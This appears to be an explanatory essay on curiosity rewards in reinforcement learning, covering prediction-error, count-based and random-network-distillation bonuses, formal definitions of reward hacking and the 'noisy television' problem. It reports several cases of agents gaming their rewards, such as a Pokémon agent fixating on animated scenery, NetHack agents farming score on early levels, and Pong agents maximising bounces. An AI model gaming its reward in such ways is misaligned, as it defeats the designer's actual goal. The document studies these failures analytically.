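# Exploitable curiosity rewards and whether an AI system's intrinsic motivation is a designed proxy

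## Curiosity as a reward, and what its failures are said to show

A curiosity reward is a number that a learning program receives for encountering something new, surprising or learnable, whether or not this helps it with any task. Artificial intelligence researchers have built such rewards since at least the early 1990s, and the rewards have helped programs with video games and robot skills that ordinary training handled badly. But a program may find a source of endless surprise, most famously a television showing random noise, and stay in front of it, collecting reward and learning nothing. One argument based on such failures is that a reward a machine can collect without learning anything was only a designer's stand-in for something else, so the curiosity was never the machine's own. This argument combines several claims, and separating them requires some terms from reinforcement learning,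 the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error.

### Agents, environments and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and is in a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the example of an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it.

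The reward function is the rule that turns events into these numbers. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, for example "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the long run, which can mean giving up reward now to get more later. Usually a later reward counts for less than an earlier one. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the agent's return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 adds about 0.37 to the return if it arrives after a hundred steps, and about 0.00004 if it arrives after a thousand. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return.

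In this formalism, every reward comes from outside the agent, even one computed in the same robot's circuits. The textbook's rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. This includes the robot's motors and sensors, a person's muscles, and the reward computation. The reward computation is included because it defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward works and still find it hard to earn, just as someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it.

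Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, warned against reading too much into the diagram that places reward outside the agent. The "agent" in the diagram is only the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning. The "critic", which scores each state and sends the reward signal, is in the box marked "environment", but in an animal it would be part of the nervous system. Barto was responding to a common view that reinforcement learning can only model extrinsic motivation, because reward arrives through a separate input channel. On his account, learning works the same way wherever the signal originates, so building a curious machine means specifying a mechanism that generates the right signals. Every reward in the formalism, including hunger, therefore comes from outside the agent, and this does not establish who wrote the reward function.

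### Why engineers pay for curiosity

Most reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy by trying small variations and moving towards those that earn more reward. When every variation earns zero, the algorithm has no basis for preferring one to another. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gives the example of a humanoid robot that an engineer wants to push a ball out of its reach. The engineer rewards the robot in proportion to the ball's speed. The robot could move the ball with a joystick-controlled toy crane, but it does not initially know that one object can act on another. Almost all random arm movements miss the joystick, so the reward stays at zero for a prohibitively long time.

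The experimenters got round this by letting the robot set itself many goals, such as moving its hand in some direction or pushing a joystick along some path, and spend most time on the goals where it was improving fastest. It practised moving its hand first and hit the joystick by accident. Practice with the joystick then led it to the crane, and practice with the crane led it to the ball. Within a few hours it could move the ball, although nothing had marked the ball as more important than the other objects.

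Rewards can also be deceptive. Oudeyer imagines a baby who wants a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard and measures success by his distance from the box. He will crawl to the foot of the cupboard and stretch out an arm. This measure discourages him from fetching a chair, the one plan that works, because he would first have to move away from the box. He would do better to forget the sweets and play for some months.

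Three families of curiosity reward recur in this literature, and Oudeyer and Kaplan give formulas for each in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* A prediction-error reward is proportional to how wrong the agent's model was about the next observation. A novelty reward is larger for events the agent has seldom met. One example is the count-based bonus, which shrinks as the agent returns to the same state. A learning-progress reward is based on the fall in prediction error. In one version, this fall is the error on an observation before the model updates on it minus the error on the same observation afterwards. An engineer can use any of these rewards alone or add it to a task reward as a bonus.

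Curiosity bonuses are in tension with advice in Sutton and Barto's chapter. They write that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture pieces and still lose. The reward should specify what to achieve, and the agent should learn how to achieve it. Adding a curiosity bonus to a task reward means rewarding a method, since exploring is usually a good way to find out how to win. Engineers accept the risk because, in a hard enough environment, an agent given only the recommended reward learns nothing.

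### Intrinsic, internal, and "for its own sake"

Researchers call curiosity rewards "intrinsic", a word that is easily confused with "internal". Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, objected that roboticists were using the two as synonyms. "Internal" and "external" describe whether a reward arises within the organism or robot or outside it, for example from other people, while "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe what kind of reward it is.

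Their example is a child who does his homework thoroughly. If he does it because his parents will punish him otherwise, his motivation is extrinsic and external. If he does it because he believes it will get him the job he dreams of, his motivation is internal, since nobody else is pressing him, but still extrinsic, since the homework serves a separate outcome. If he does it because he enjoys the mathematics as he would a video game, his motivation is both internal and intrinsic.

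Oudeyer and Kaplan wanted a criterion for machines that did not depend on enjoyment, and they took one from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. On this view, a reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, whatever the information is about. Surprise qualifies because it compares what the agent expected with what it observed, and the calculation is the same for a camera and a thermometer. A reward for keeping the battery charged does not qualify, even if the robot computes it internally, because the formula has to treat one particular channel as a measure of energy. Curiosity rewards are therefore intrinsic and internal in Oudeyer and Kaplan's terms. The textbook's formalism places them outside the agent because it draws the boundary around the learning component, while Oudeyer and Kaplan draw it around the whole robot.

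The line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward may not be sharp either. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis took an evolutionary approach and concluded that the two kinds of reward signal lie along a continuum, with no hard and fast features separating them. Berlyne's criterion is still easier to use for sorting formulas, because anyone can apply it by reading the formula.

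Psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" in yet another sense. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, whom Oudeyer and Kaplan quote, defined it as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". This definition concerns what a person gets from the activity and whether she is using it to obtain something further. A formula for surprise can fully meet Berlyne's criterion, but that doesn't settle whether the machine running it gets any satisfaction.

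Ordinary curiosity also has a structure that the formulas mostly lack. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, studied the state people report when they say "I am curious to know X". A person in this state wants a particular piece of information and stops being curious about it once they have it. They suggest that learners built on existing machine-curiosity frameworks would not show the full range of this behaviour. For example, a reader of a detective story who wants to know how a stain got on the wall stops wondering when the book explains it. A general reward for surprise isn't tied to a particular question, so no answer would end the learner's search.

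### Reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of "gaming" a reward. It uses two reward functions, a true one that captures what somebody wants and a proxy that the agent trains on. The pair is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy value J₁ and lowers the true value J₂, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

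The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. This reversal makes the proxy and the owner's true reward a hackable pair. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces a reversal. A reward can therefore omit something of value and still be safe to maximise, at least in this small setting.

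In a hypothetical curiosity example, a designer wants an agent to enter as many rooms of a building as it can in 100 steps, and gives it an undiscounted reward of 1 for every camera image that differs from all earlier ones. Policy A walks the corridors, enters 20 rooms and sees 60 new images. Policy B stops in the first room in front of a flickering screen and sees 95 new images.

| Policy | New images (proxy) | Rooms entered (true objective) |
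|---|---|---|
| A: walk the corridors | 60 | 20 |
| B: watch the screen | 95 | 1 |

A switch from A to B raises the proxy by 35 and costs the designer 19 rooms.

The definition is symmetric, so swapping the column headings makes entering rooms a hackable proxy for seeing new images. A case like this can show that two standards conflict, but someone still has to specify which is the real one. The definition is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including policies that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. Almost any curiosity reward is therefore hackable with respect to almost any task, so hackability alone is weak evidence of bad design.

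Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more selective test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. If the agent in the building had begun by wandering at random and entering five rooms, and new images had tended to correlate with new rooms on those walks, policy B would count as hacking because it enters only one room. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this test and describes it as less strict than Skalse's. The test is closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking, which is that the proxy looked reasonable but optimising it made things worse than before.

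Both definitions also apply to ordinary task rewards. In NetHack, a dungeon game, winning is so rare that a reward for winning alone gives agents nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly train on the game score. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of descending. The score is an extrinsic reward by any of the definitions above. Reward hacking also covers tampering, in which the agent interferes with the reward function or its inputs. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case.

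### The argument and its three claims

Dharna and colleagues also describe a clear failure of a curiosity reward. A developer named Whidden was training an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, and rewarded it whenever a shrunken copy of the screen had no close match among those already stored. The agent soon learned to leave the starting room, but then stopped at a spot in the first town where rippling water, animated flowers and people walking about kept combining into new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

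The argument from cases like this one to a conclusion about motivation has six steps.

1. Training moves an agent towards whatever policy earns the most reward.
2. For some curiosity rewards, policies that earn the most, or at least a great deal, are plainly not exploration. The agent watches flowers, or a noisy screen.
3. By the reward's own measure such a policy is a success. It is a failure only by a standard that lies outside the reward.
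4. So the reward stands in for something else that it was chosen to bring about. (The proxy claim.)
5. Someone other than the agent did the choosing and wrote the reward function. (The authorship claim.)
6. So the motivation is not the agent's own. (The ownership claim.)

Step 2 needs care even before the claims begin. A degenerate optimum is a policy that scores highest on a reward while missing the reward's purpose, but a training run rarely shows that a policy scores highest. Whidden's agent found something that earned more reward than walking to the next town. Nobody established whether another policy would have earned even more.

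The last three steps need separate support. The best evidence for the proxy claim is usually what the designer was trying to do. Whidden has said that he meant his reward to encourage exploration of the game world, and his fix is consistent with that. The flower-watching alone could not have established the proxy claim, because the conflict between new screens and new places is symmetric, like Skalse's definition, and so doesn't identify which of the two is the proxy.

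Who authored a reward is a question about its history, and the answer doesn't determine whether the reward is a proxy. A chess program's reward of 1 for a win has an outside author, but winning is what that author wants, so the reward doesn't stand in for anything else. Oudeyer's baby adopts distance to the sweets as a measure of success himself, and that measure is still a poor proxy.

The ownership claim depends on the premise that a motive cannot belong to an agent if someone else put it there for their own purposes, and neither of the other claims supplies that premise. Reinforcement learning theory does not settle whether it is true. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the reward as defining the agent's goal, and a page later as "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". Sutton and Barto evidently saw no conflict between the two descriptions, and anyone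 who accepts the ownership claim has to explain why there is one.

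## The television in the maze and the prediction-error reward

Whidden's experiment did not show how long the agent would have kept earning reward for watching flowers, or whether anything else would have earned it more. A short calculation can answer both questions for the prediction-error reward.

### Surprisal and entropy

An agent that earns this reward carries a model of its surroundings. At each step the model takes the current observation xₜ and the chosen action aₜ, and gives a probability p to every observation that might come next. The agent acts, observes xₜ₊₁ and receives

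rₜ = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ).

This quantity is called surprisal, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The reward is 0 bits for an observation to which the model gave a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and 3 bits for a probability of one eighth. The model trains on whatever the agent sees, so a place that gives a high reward at first should give less as the model improves.

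For images, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used a simpler version. Their model f makes one guess about the next observation, and the reward is the squared distance between the guess and what the agent then sees:

rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².

Here φ converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, that is usually much shorter than the list of pixels. Squared error is a special case of surprisal. If the model's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around its guess, the negative logarithm of that curve is the squared distance from the guess, apart from a scaling factor and an added constant.

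Now suppose that the model has finished learning, so that its probabilities match the true ones, P. The average reward for a step is then

Σ P(x) × (−log P(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible next observation x. This is the definition of entropy, the standard measure of how random an outcome is. It is zero if only one outcome is possible and positive otherwise. Even a perfect model of a fair coin brings in 1 bit per toss.

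While a model is still learning, its average reward is higher than the entropy. The excess measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and it shrinks as the model learns, while the entropy stays the same. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, similarly divide the expected squared error into noise from randomness in the environment, bias from a model that cannot fit the truth, and variance from a shortage of experience. They argue that a curious agent should look for high variance, because that is where more experience would help. But the agent observes only the total error.

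Suppose a small building has a television and a corridor. Each button press sets the television to one of eight equally likely channels, and the model already assigns the correct probabilities to them. The corridor always ends in the same view, but the model starts by giving eight possible views equal probability. After n visits, it gives the true view a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 8), following a standard rule for learning from counts.

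| Press or visit | Television (bits) | Corridor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd | 3 | 2.17 |
| 5th | 3 | 1.26 |
| 10th | 3 | 0.77 |
| 100th | 3 | 0.10 |
| Total for the first 100 | 300 | 34.6 |

The first visit to the corridor gives the agent 3 bits of reward, the same as a press of the button, but the hundredth gives only about a thirtieth of that. New corridors would not help the agent much either. If each one were twenty steps from the last, the agent would receive 3 bits for going there, when it could have received 60 by staying at the button.

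Nothing in this building yields more than 3 bits a step, so no policy can collect more reward than pressing the button forever. If the designer wanted the agent to learn about the building, that policy is a degenerate optimum in the strict sense. If the television had only two channels, each press would yield only 1 bit, and an agent with unexplored corridors one or two steps away would do better to visit those first. But in any finite building the agent would eventually run out of new corridors, and the television would still provide reward.

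### Schmidhuber's proposal and his objection to it

In his 1990 dissertation and in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for its prediction errors. His design has a world model, which predicts what the program will observe, and a controller, which chooses the actions. The controller receives reinforcement whenever an observation differs from the prediction.

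In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) expected the controller to bring about situations that the model predicted badly. As the model learned from them, the reinforcement would disappear. The controller would then get "bored" (his word) and turn to parts of the environment that were still unpredictable.

He had already seen that this might fail in a partly random environment, because the model keeps making wrong predictions and the controller keeps receiving reinforcement "although it cannot be expected that the world model will improve". A milder difficulty he noted is that some regularities are much harder to learn than others. It would be sensible to start with the easy ones, but the size of an error does not show how hard it will be to remove. To address both problems, he proposed rewarding learning progress instead of error.

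In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber wrote that the first version "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. He also described an early form of the television problem by comparing an agent that always stays in the dark with one in front of a screen of white noise. An agent rewarded for surprisal gets no reward in the dark once its model has learned to predict the darkness, but it gets a large reward at the screen. Schmidhuber called both situations boring because neither contains a regularity that the agent could still discover.

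The evidence that the first prediction-error reward was a proxy comes from Schmidhuber's own writing. He wanted the world model to improve and used error as a sign of where improvement was likely. He worked out that error could be high where improvement was unlikely, long before anyone put a television in a maze.

### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

Another way to deal with noise is to keep the error reward and change what the model predicts. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Where each leaf will be in the next image is extremely hard to predict, so a model that predicts pixels keeps making errors, and the agent keeps getting reward for looking at the tree.

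Pathak and colleagues divide the causes of change in an agent's observations into three groups: things the agent controls; things it can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else; and things it can't control that don't affect it, such as moving leaves. They want curiosity to ignore the third group because, they argue, the agent has no reason to know about it.

Nobody could list the irrelevant parts of every environment by hand, so "Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" trains a neural network to leave them out. The network converts the observations before and after an action into features, φ(xₜ) and φ(xₜ₊₁), and uses them to predict which action the agent took. This is called an inverse-dynamics model because it works backwards from the effect to the action. If the agent turns left, the walls shift across the image, so features that record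 the position of the walls improve the prediction. Leaves blowing in the wind move the same way whatever the agent does, so recording them does not improve the prediction, and training does nothing to keep them in the features.

A second network, the forward model, predicts φ(xₜ₊₁) from φ(xₜ) and the action. The curiosity reward is the forward model's squared error multiplied by a scaling factor. If the features don't encode the leaves, the leaves' movement cannot produce an error, and the agent gets no curiosity reward for watching them.

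The method works better for things the agent controls than for things it doesn't, such as the car. An approaching car may matter a great deal to the agent but be no help in guessing which way the agent just turned. Burda and colleagues list as a possible weakness that the features may omit important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect.

Pathak and colleagues tested their reward in VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game *Doom*, on a map of nine rooms. The agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise, and had at most 2,100 steps to find it. An agent without curiosity failed to learn the task when it started about 270 steps from the vest, while curious agents learned it from that distance, whether their models predicted pixels or inverse-dynamics features.

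The researchers then replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The pixel-predicting agent did much worse, while the agent with inverse-dynamics features still learned to reach the vest. When they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, so a fluctuating bonus alone could not explain the benefit. However, the white-noise test covered only noise that the agent did not control, like the leaves.

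The same study found a failure of the opposite kind. An agent trained only with the curiosity reward on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. After more curiosity-only training on the third level, the average fell to 98. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict what came before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly degenerated. They compare this to boredom. The reward did not lead the agent to go back and practise the difficult jump, because it depends on prediction errors and the agent's model was making very few.

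### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

Burda, Pathak and colleagues then tested this kind of curiosity on a much larger scale. Their 54 environments consisted of 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of *Pong* in which both players learn, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. In most of the experiments, prediction error was the only reward, and the researchers used the game score only to measure the agents' performance.

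The researchers compared several choices of φ. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Inverse-dynamics features worked well, and the researchers were surprised that the output of an untrained network with random weights did too. They suggest that random features help because the features stay fixed, so the forward model's targets don't change during training. Learned features still seemed to transfer better to new levels of *Mario*.

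Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Over most of the training period, the figures were lower, about 71% and 67%. The *Mario* agent improved further when the researchers ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel instead of 128. It then reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

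In *Breakout*, an agent can collect points without being rewarded for them. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and each brick is worth points. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. An agent rewarded for prediction errors therefore keeps hitting bricks, and its score rises as a by-product.

The agents also learned to avoid dying, although nobody had written a reward for survival. Training programs normally receive a signal when a game ends and count no reward after that point, which can make survival valuable for reasons unrelated to curiosity. In *Breakout*, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score. Burda and colleagues removed the signal to avoid teaching survival by accident, so death became just another transition, from wherever the agent was to the start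 of the game. The agents still avoided it because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so returning there earned little reward.

When a curious agent played *Pong* against a computer opponent, matches grew longer while the score levelled off, and the researchers concluded that the agent was maximising bounces instead of points. When two curious agents played each other, the rallies eventually became long enough to break the console emulator, which began to cycle through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agents' actions.

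Curious agents scored well surprisingly often, given that their reward didn't include the game's points. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happened because designers arrange a game as a kind of curriculum, guiding players from one challenge to the next. In a game like that, looking for something new and playing well are much the same. They did not test this explanation. If they are right, the agents succeeded partly because people had arranged the environments for human players decades earlier, and the same reward might do much worse in an environment that nobody had arranged.

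In some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random play. The researchers suggest that the score may have had little to do with what the agents were exploring, or that the agents may have explored inefficiently. If the score and the surprise were uncorrelated from the start, this was not reward hacking by Laidlaw's test.

Burda and colleagues call the game score "just a proxy for pure exploration", since a game can give points for arbitrary things. They used the score as a stand-in for measurement and the prediction error as a stand-in for training. They also wanted agents to learn from environments without a hand-made reward and then do better on some task that people care about.

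### Adding the television

Burda and colleagues did not see agents get stuck on randomness in the games, so they built an environment to show the effect. The environment is a literal version of what they describe as a common thought experiment.

The researchers started with a maze of nine rooms made in Unity, a game engine. The agent begins in the room furthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, agents did not find the goal in any trial. When the researchers added a prediction-error bonus, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time, with either random or inverse-dynamics features.

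In preliminary experiments on five Atari games with rare rewards, a small curiosity bonus raised the average score in four. In the fifth, *Private Eye*, the average fell from about 5,020 to about 3,036. The averages came from three runs per game with an untuned bonus, and the researchers put little weight on them.

They then placed a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both types of features, but in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. They measured a severe delay rather than the "irresistible attraction" described in the thought experiment.

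This is compatible with the entropy calculation, which identifies the best policy for an agent rewarded only for surprisal. The agents in the maze also received a reward of 1 at the goal. Whether surprisal or the goal yields more reward depends on how large the bonus is compared with the task reward. Training can also settle on a policy that is not the best available. Burda and colleagues report how the television affected the agents' task reward, but not how much time the agents spent watching it.

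The prediction-error reward did worse in a later test without a goal. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) applied the raw version in a world where some cells behave predictably and others produce new random pixels on every visit. The random cells kept generating reward however long training went on, and the paper describes the result as "complete failure".

Random features offered no protection in the maze because they are not trained to leave anything out, so they include the television picture. Inverse-dynamics features were supposed to filter out noise, but they failed because the agent had what Mavor-Parker and colleagues call a remote control. Moving leaves give no information about what the agent just did. But when the television picture changes, the agent has probably pressed the button, so the picture helps in guessing the action, and training keeps it in the features. The forward model then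 has to predict features that depend on the next channel, which it cannot do.

*CIG* (2026), which uses screens of this kind as a test, describes an agent that fully controls when the picture changes but has no control over what appears. Such a screen does not fit into any one of Pathak's three groups, because the timing of the change belongs with what the agent controls and the content belongs in the same group as the leaves. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, this weakness motivated random network distillation, a bonus that does not involve predicting the result of an action.

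The maze and the games date from 2018, and researchers are still working on the problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) and *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describe parts of it as open, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines several kinds of reward for similar faults.

Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can also get stuck without any randomness in the environment if its learning algorithm is poor, its model is too simple for what it has to predict, or it sees only part of the environment. Their agents received only the four most recent frames of a game. To an agent with that little memory, a lamp that switches on every thousand frames would seem to come on at random, although an agent with a clock could predict it perfectly.

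Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, likewise names the predictor's computational limits as one cause of errors that never go away. He also uses the digits of π to show what simple statistical learning misses. A short program can compute all of them, but a learner that looks for statistical patterns in the last few digits can only guess the next one. A screen that displayed the digits in sequence would give such a learner a prediction-error reward of about 3.3 bits per digit for ever, but no reward to a learner that had found the program. An engineer who finds an agent stuck in front of a screen therefore cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether the screen is random or the agent needs a better model.

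## Novelty bonuses from visit counts and random network distillation

An agent need not work out whether a screen is random if its reward ignores what comes next. A count-based bonus depends only on how often the agent has visited a state. The usual form is

β / √N,

where N is the number of visits and β is a constant that sets the size of the bonus relative to the task reward. With β at 1, the first visit to a state yields 1, the fourth yields 0.5 and the hundredth yields 0.1.

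The square root comes from statistics. As an agent keeps trying an action, it becomes more certain about where the action leads and what reward it brings. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that the margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus follows the agent's remaining uncertainty. In 2008 Strehl and Littman used this bonus in an algorithm with a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. A year later, Kolter and Ng proved that a bonus no larger than a multiple of 1/N cannot give such a guarantee, because it fades too fast and the agent explores too little. Over 100 visits, 1/√N adds up to about 18.6 and 1/N to only about 5.2.

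The proxy claim is easy to establish for these bonuses because their designers openly state that they use the visit count as a stand-in for uncertainty. The count rises with every visit, even if the agent learns nothing and remains just as uncertain.

### When noise defeats a count

Suppose a television shows one of ten pictures at random whenever the agent looks at it, and the agent counts each picture as a separate state. After 1,000 looks, the agent has seen each picture about 100 times, so another look earns a bonus of about 0.1. A prediction-error reward for the same television would stay at about 3.3 bits per look indefinitely.

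An agent that maximizes its count-based bonus will still watch this television occasionally. If moving took no time, it would do best to keep all its counts roughly equal. In a building with 90 other views, it would then spend about a tenth of its time on the television's ten pictures, about as much as on any ten other views.

If the television is instead a screen of 400 pixels, each black or white at random, it has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. The chance that any image appears twice in a billion looks is far below one in 10¹⁰⁰, so nearly every look yields the full bonus of 1. The bonus would shrink once the agent had seen every image many times, but no program could run for that long, so in practice watching the screen remains the best policy.

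### Pseudo-counts

The same problem arises in ordinary game video, even without a noisy screen, because two frames are rarely identical. The true count of a frame is almost always zero, so the bonus cannot distinguish a new room from a familiar one in which an enemy has moved by one pixel.

Bellemare and colleagues get round this by inferring a count from a density model, which gives a probability to every possible observation on the basis of what the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives to an observation x just before the agent sees it. Let ρ′ be the probability that the model would give to x again, immediately after training on it once. If the model were simply counting, with x making up N̂ of n̂ observations, these probabilities would be

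ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1).

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

For a model that simply counts, the formula returns the true count. If x has appeared twice in ten observations, ρ is 2/10, ρ′ is 3/11, and N̂ is exactly 2. The formula is more useful for a model that generalises. Suppose a frame is new but resembles earlier ones, and observing it once raises the model's probability for it from 0.010 to 0.012. Then N̂ is 0.010 × 0.988 / 0.002, or about 4.9, as if the agent had already seen the frame about five times. Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01), which gives about 0.022 for this frame and 0.5 for one with a pseudo-count of zero.

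They tested the method on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. A scripted player waited for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for the next 250,000, and repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, although the cars were in different positions each time. They then trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps and very few rewards. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, an agent with the pseudo-count bonus learned to travel consistently through 15 rooms.

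Whether noise defeats a pseudo-count depends on the density model. A very simple model might treat each of the 400 pixels as independent and learn how often it is white. After n looks at the random screen, it gives each pixel's colour a probability of about 1/2, and one more look raises this to (n/2 + 1)/(n + 1). Across 400 pixels, the ratio of ρ′ to ρ is then about ((n + 2)/(n + 1))⁴⁰⁰. For large n, the pseudo-count is roughly n/400, so the bonus fades as it would for a television that shows only 400 different pictures.

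| Looks | Ten pictures, true counts | 400 random pixels, true counts | 400 random pixels, pseudo-counts from the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 40,000 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.02 |

The figures are for one look with β set to 1. Bellemare and colleagues used a more elaborate model, so their numbers would differ. But the calculation shows that a density model can learn the general pattern of noise and treat new noise images as familiar, even when no image repeats.

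This depends on the model learning more slowly as it gains experience, a condition that *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) highlights for neural networks. Suppose instead that a model always moves its probabilities 1% of the way towards the latest observation. On the ten-picture television, each picture keeps a probability of about 0.1, so the formula gives a pseudo-count of 9.9 and a bonus of about 0.32 however many times the agent has looked. The learning rule keeps the bonus from fading here, since an ordinary count could handle ten pictures.

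Bellemare and colleagues also compared the pseudo-count with information gain, a measure of how much an observation changes the model's beliefs. They proved that information gain is at most 1/N̂ for a broad class of models. At a pseudo-count of 100, an observation therefore provides at most 0.01 units of information, while the bonus is 0.1 if β is 1. The bonus is then at least ten times the information gain, and the ratio grows as the state becomes more familiar.

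### Counting in small worlds

*RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) tested true counts against a noisy object in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. The object was a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a particular action. Curiosity based on inverse-dynamics features did worse with the ball present. The counting agent still learned the task but needed more training, probably because each new colour created more rare states. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite this result as showing that counting agents reliably escape noisy televisions in MiniGrid. The result fits the calculation for the ten-picture television, since the ball has a limited set of colours, but it comes from a single task with five training runs per method.

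The advantage also depends on what the agent counts. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) compared four intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid. When agents received a compact description of each grid square, the 1/√N bonus produced the best exploration. When agents received colour images of the same worlds, there were too many distinct images to count, so the researchers hashed each image into a short code and counted the codes. Exploration then became much worse, even without a noisy television. They attribute the drop mostly to the difficulty of learning a good representation of the images.

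Counting did less well in a newer test, even though the world was small. *Curiosity-Critic* uses a grid of 900 cells, half with a fixed pattern of 200 black-or-white pixels and half with random pixels. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the error of each agent's model on the fixed patterns. Predicting one half for every pixel gives an error of about 7.07. Agents with a visit-count bonus averaged 5.59 over five runs, while agents that moved at random averaged 2.35.

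According to the paper, the count-based bonus spreads visits over the grid whether or not the agent can learn anything from a cell. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a random walk also visits cells regardless of what can be learned there, and it did far better. The result does show that an agent can avoid getting stuck at one noisy cell and still learn little about the rest of its world.

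### How random network distillation works

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) looked for a bonus that behaves like one based on visit counts but works on images and takes little compute. Their method uses two neural networks.

1. Before training starts, the programmer creates a target network with random weights and never changes it. It converts each image x into a list of numbers, f(x).
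2. The programmer creates a predictor network, which also converts images into lists of numbers, f̂(x).
3. When the agent sees an image, the program runs both networks on it and gives the agent a bonus of ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², the squared distance between the two lists.
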